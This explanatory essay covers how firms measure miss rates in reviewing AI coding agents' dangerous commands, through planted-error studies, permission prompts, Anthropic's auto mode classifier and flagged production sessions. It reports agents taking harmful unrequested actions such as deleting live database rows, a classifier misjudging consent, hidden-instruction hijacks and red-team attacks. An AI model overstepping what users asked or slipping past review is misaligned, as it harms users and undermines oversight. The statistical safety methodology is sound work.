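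The effect of expertise depends on the type of error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted mistakes in giving opioids, nurses and healthcare assistants checked expiry dates more diligently, while physicians were more likely to notice a documented allergy. A study of "experienced staff" may overstate or understate how well another experienced group would do. An average error rate can also be wrong for an unusually careful team. Anthropic, for example, calls its auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

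A display can affect how often people miss errors and how often they raise false alarms. *Effects of colour-coded compartmentalised syringe trays on anaesthetic drug error detection* tested 52 anaesthetic staff under mental load. They judged colour-coded trays more accurately than ordinary ones, including trays with no error, so the colours also reduced false alarms.

Permission prompts often make danger hard to see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports from real use of AI agents and found that human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge, because prompts show a command but not its effect on files. A request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. If researchers plant only commands that name the folder they would delete, they will understate how often people miss commands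 whose danger is hidden.

### From a miss rate to a number of harmful approvals

To estimate how many dangerous commands its programmers will approve, a firm needs three numbers:

expected harmful approvals = prompts × share dangerous × miss rate

Suppose the programmers answer 100,000 prompts in a year, one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, and they miss 86.4% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did. The result is

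100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.864 ≈ 8.6

Even if all three numbers are right, the count for a given year could vary by chance from about 3 to 15. The formula also leaves out commands that run without a prompt because of a standing rule.

The one in 10,000 is an assumption, and changing it can matter far more than changing the miss rate.

| Share of prompts that are dangerous | Miss rate 43.2% | Miss rate 86.4% | Miss rate 100% |
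|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.3 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 43 | 86 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 432 | 864 | 1,000 |

If Anthropic's testers had twice the miss rate of the firm's programmers, the estimate is double what it should be. If the firm's guess at how often danger occurs is off by a factor of 100, so is the estimate. Because the miss rate is already 86.4%, the estimate of 8.6 harmful approvals would rise by at most 1.4 if real users are less careful than the testers.

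The firm should therefore put much of its effort into measuring how often danger occurs. Checking a random sample is the simplest way, but it is inefficient when danger is rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. By the 3/n rule, finding none in that sample shows only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts are dangerous, so there could still be up to 26 harmful approvals a year.

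A classifier can make the search more efficient. Suppose it flags 500 of the 100,000 prompts, and engineers who check all 500 find eight dangerous commands. Because the classifier may have missed some, they also check a random 5,000 of the 99,500 unflagged prompts, and find none. Up to about 60 dangerous commands could still remain among the unflagged prompts, so the total is between eight and about 68, and the firm should expect the programmers to approve between seven and about 59 of them.

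### Reweighting easy and hard errors

The miss rate also depends on which errors the researcher planted. Suppose programmers miss 40% of easy commands, which openly name the folder they would delete, and 90% of hard ones, which hide the deletion in a script. A study with equal numbers of each reports a miss rate of 65%. If nine in ten of the firm's real dangerous commands are hard, the rate to expect at work is

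0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 90% = 85%

The study should also include plenty of hard commands, because most of the uncertainty in the 85% comes from the 90%.

*Room of errors simulation for improving patient safety knowledge* reports miss rates for different kinds of error. Eight teams of nursing students searched a simulated hospital room for 23 staged errors and found 77.2% overall. They missed 8.3% of errors in confirming prescriptions and 43.8% of errors in identifying patients. For a ward with only these two kinds of error, the students' results would imply a miss rate of 15% if four in five were prescription errors and 37% if four in five were identification errors.

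Reweighting assumes that the errors within each kind are about as hard to find in the study as at work. This assumption can fail badly. The nursing study had only two identification errors, and seven of the eight teams found one while only two found the other. The 43.8% would change a lot if the ward's identification errors were mostly like one or the other.

Automated reviewers have the same problem. Anthropic tested an early version of the auto mode classifier on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and on 52 real cases in which its agent went further than the user wanted. The classifier missed 5.7% of the artificial attempts but 17% of the real cases. With so few real cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% runs from about 9% to 30%. The real cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they don't include dangerous actions that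 nobody noticed. If those actions were also harder for the classifier to recognise, its overall miss rate is higher than 17%.

Weighting can't give a rate for errors the study didn't include. Suppose a fifth of the firm's dangerous commands are unlike anything the researcher planted, and programmers miss 85% of the rest. The overall miss rate could be anywhere from 68%, if they catch all of that fifth, to 88%, if they catch none of it.

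### Laboratory workers who didn't know they were in a test

Biosafety researchers have checked whether test conditions change an error rate. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* identifies human error as the largest part of the risk of laboratory accidents but notes a lack of data on human reliability. To provide some, Kim, Wyneken and colleagues (2024) counted spills in two settings for *Rate of Errors During Routine Biological Manipulations*, using GloGerm, a harmless tracer, to show where liquid had landed.

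Volunteers at two US universities repeatedly pipetted a liquid they knew was harmless into 96-well plates, and the researchers inspected the work area after each plate. In clinical laboratories in Brazil, Jordan and Tunisia, the researchers slipped dummy samples into the normal workflow. Staff processed them like patients' samples, and the researchers checked for contamination at the end of the shift.

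The median volunteer with significant laboratory experience made about four errors per 1,000 manipulations, and the median volunteer with little experience made about eight. Kim and colleagues describe the error rates in the two settings as comparable and conclude that studies of volunteers handling harmless material can reproduce real laboratory conditions.

That is good evidence that knowing about the test doesn't greatly change the rate of this kind of error. This makes sense for pipetting, because spills are usually slips of the hand, which people can't prevent just by deciding to be careful. The volunteers also noticed at most 52% of their own errors, so they couldn't have corrected them all.

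The agreement doesn't show that tests of permission prompts are equally realistic. People can choose how carefully they read a prompt, and they may take more care while someone is watching, as with hand cleaning in hospitals.

Even for pipetting, two opposite effects could have cancelled each other out. The settings differed in the workers, the country, the task and the time of inspection, as well as in whether people knew about the test. Suppose knowing about the test halved the volunteers' error rate, but the monotony of filling plates doubled it. The rates would match even though the test conditions had a large effect. A better check would be to have the same workers do the same task with both openly harmless and disguised samples.

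A comparison also needs a lot of data before agreement between the two settings' rates means much. Researchers would need about 5,800 independent manipulations in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of eight and four per 1,000.

### What Anthropic's production sessions show

A firm could avoid the problems of test conditions by measuring harm in real work. Anthropic did this with its coding agent in May and June 2026, using sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on scored 7 for severity.

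Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that scored 7 or more for severity and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions also did worse at every other level of severity tested. These figures measure consequences in real projects, which planted-error studies can't do, but they don't show that auto mode caused the difference.

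Selection by flagging is one reason, because the percentages leave out every session that wasn't flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind and that all serious harm occurred in flagged ones:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |
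| Share of all sessions with such harm | 0.063% | 0.072% |

In this example, auto mode has the lower rate among flagged sessions but the higher rate overall. This would happen if Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often. They might do so if they flagged sessions in which the classifier had blocked something, since many of these would contain no harm. Anthropic hasn't published the flagging rates. It also hasn't published the number of sessions, so nobody can calculate a confidence interval.

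Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode didn't become a default until August. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced it as a research preview, recommended using it in isolated environments, where an agent can do less damage. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users who followed this advice would have kept their riskiest work in manual mode. Suppose serious harm occurred only in sessions that could reach a production system, and in 15% of those whichever mode people used. If 42% of the flagged manual sessions but only 16% of the flagged auto mode sessions could reach one, the rates of serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4% even if auto mode prevented nothing.

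The choice also depends on the person. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that the freedom developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. Comparing the two modes therefore also means comparing different people, and adjusting for the type of task would remove only part of the difference.

Grading by a model could bias the comparison in either direction. If the grader wrongly saw serious harm in 2% of harmless sessions in both modes and made no other mistakes, the true rates would be about 0.4% in auto mode and 4.4% in the other mode, and auto mode would look much better than it does now. But the grader may make different mistakes in the two modes. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its classifier had let through and found that it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A grader that made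 the same mistake would count those actions as requested and leave them out of the 2.4%. It would have to make this mistake in about 62% of the harmful auto mode sessions to account for the whole gap. People who don't know which mode was in use could grade a sample to see how often this happens.

Some of the biases may also understate auto mode's benefit. Auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption, so each session gives it more chances to do harm, and a comparison per action might favour auto mode more strongly. The classifier also caught far more of the planted commands than people did. That result and the production figures together make it likely that auto mode is safer than careless manual review, but the production figures don't establish that switching to it would cut serious harm by the 62% that the two percentages suggest.

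Random assignment would address the problem of users choosing their own mode. For example, Anthropic could have given a random half of accounts the new default in August and the other half a month later. The two halves would have had similar users, projects and access to production systems. Because some people would switch modes, the main analysis should compare accounts by the default they were assigned. It should also count harm per account rather than per session, in case one mode leads people to run fewer but longer sessions.

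Random assignment wouldn't fix problems with how sessions were flagged or graded. Anthropic would also need graders who didn't know which mode each session used to review a random sample of all sessions from both groups. If serious harm occurred in 0.06% of manual sessions and auto mode halved that rate, detecting the difference would take about 78,000 independent sessions in each group. Few firms have that many sessions, but Anthropic does because its agent is popular.

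### The order in which to check a claimed rate

A reviewer can save time by starting with the faults that no later analysis can repair.

1. Find the number of opportunities for the error. The 97% approval rate fails here, because it also counts safe prompts.

2. Ask who decided which answers were right, and whether they did so without relying on the operators' judgement.

3. Look for missing people, sessions and tasks. The production comparison runs into trouble at this point, because it covers only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data.

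4. Count the people and the different errors, then work out the confidence interval. The testers' 86.4% miss rate is precise about people, but Anthropic didn't publish how many different commands it planted.

5. Compare the study with the intended use, looking at stakes, frequency, workload, expertise, knowledge of the test, interface and model version.

6. If the claim includes a number of expected harms, find the assumed frequency of danger and the assumed mix of errors, and change both to see how far the answer moves.

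### When to measure again

A new model is the clearest reason to repeat a measurement, because it may make rarer or subtler mistakes. The firm should plant errors collected from the new model instead of reusing the old ones. Results can also be out of date by the time they are published. Anthropic reported that 5.83% of attempts to hijack OpenAI's coding agent with hidden instructions succeeded in a test, but noted that OpenAI had released a new version of the agent's automatic reviewer the week before, which could change the result.

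A control can also change while keeping its name. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial attacks, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across these attacks and the ones Apollo had shared with Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic.

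The firm needs a new measurement if it rewords its approval prompt or changes what the prompt displays. It can reuse the old planted commands, but it should measure needless refusals as well as misses. It also needs a new measurement if different people will use the agent or if the agent will do different work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, but the August figures come only from its coding agent.

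Users' habits can change even if the software doesn't. The share of Claude Code users with a standing rule for shell commands grew by about 5 percentage points every five weeks in mid-2026. Users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's article on building auto mode, and 97% according to its August article. They may have become less careful, or the more careful ones may have stopped using manual approval. Either would be a reason to measure the miss rate again, as would a serious incident caused by an error unlike any the firm had planted.

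The firm needs records to notice such changes, but only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited what their agents did. The firm can also keep a small measurement running, for example by planting 100 dangerous commands a month, each with a different programmer. If the true miss rate were 20%, the firm would see 29 or more misses in only about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 35%, it would see that many in about 91% of months, so 29 misses is a reasonable threshold for starting a full study.
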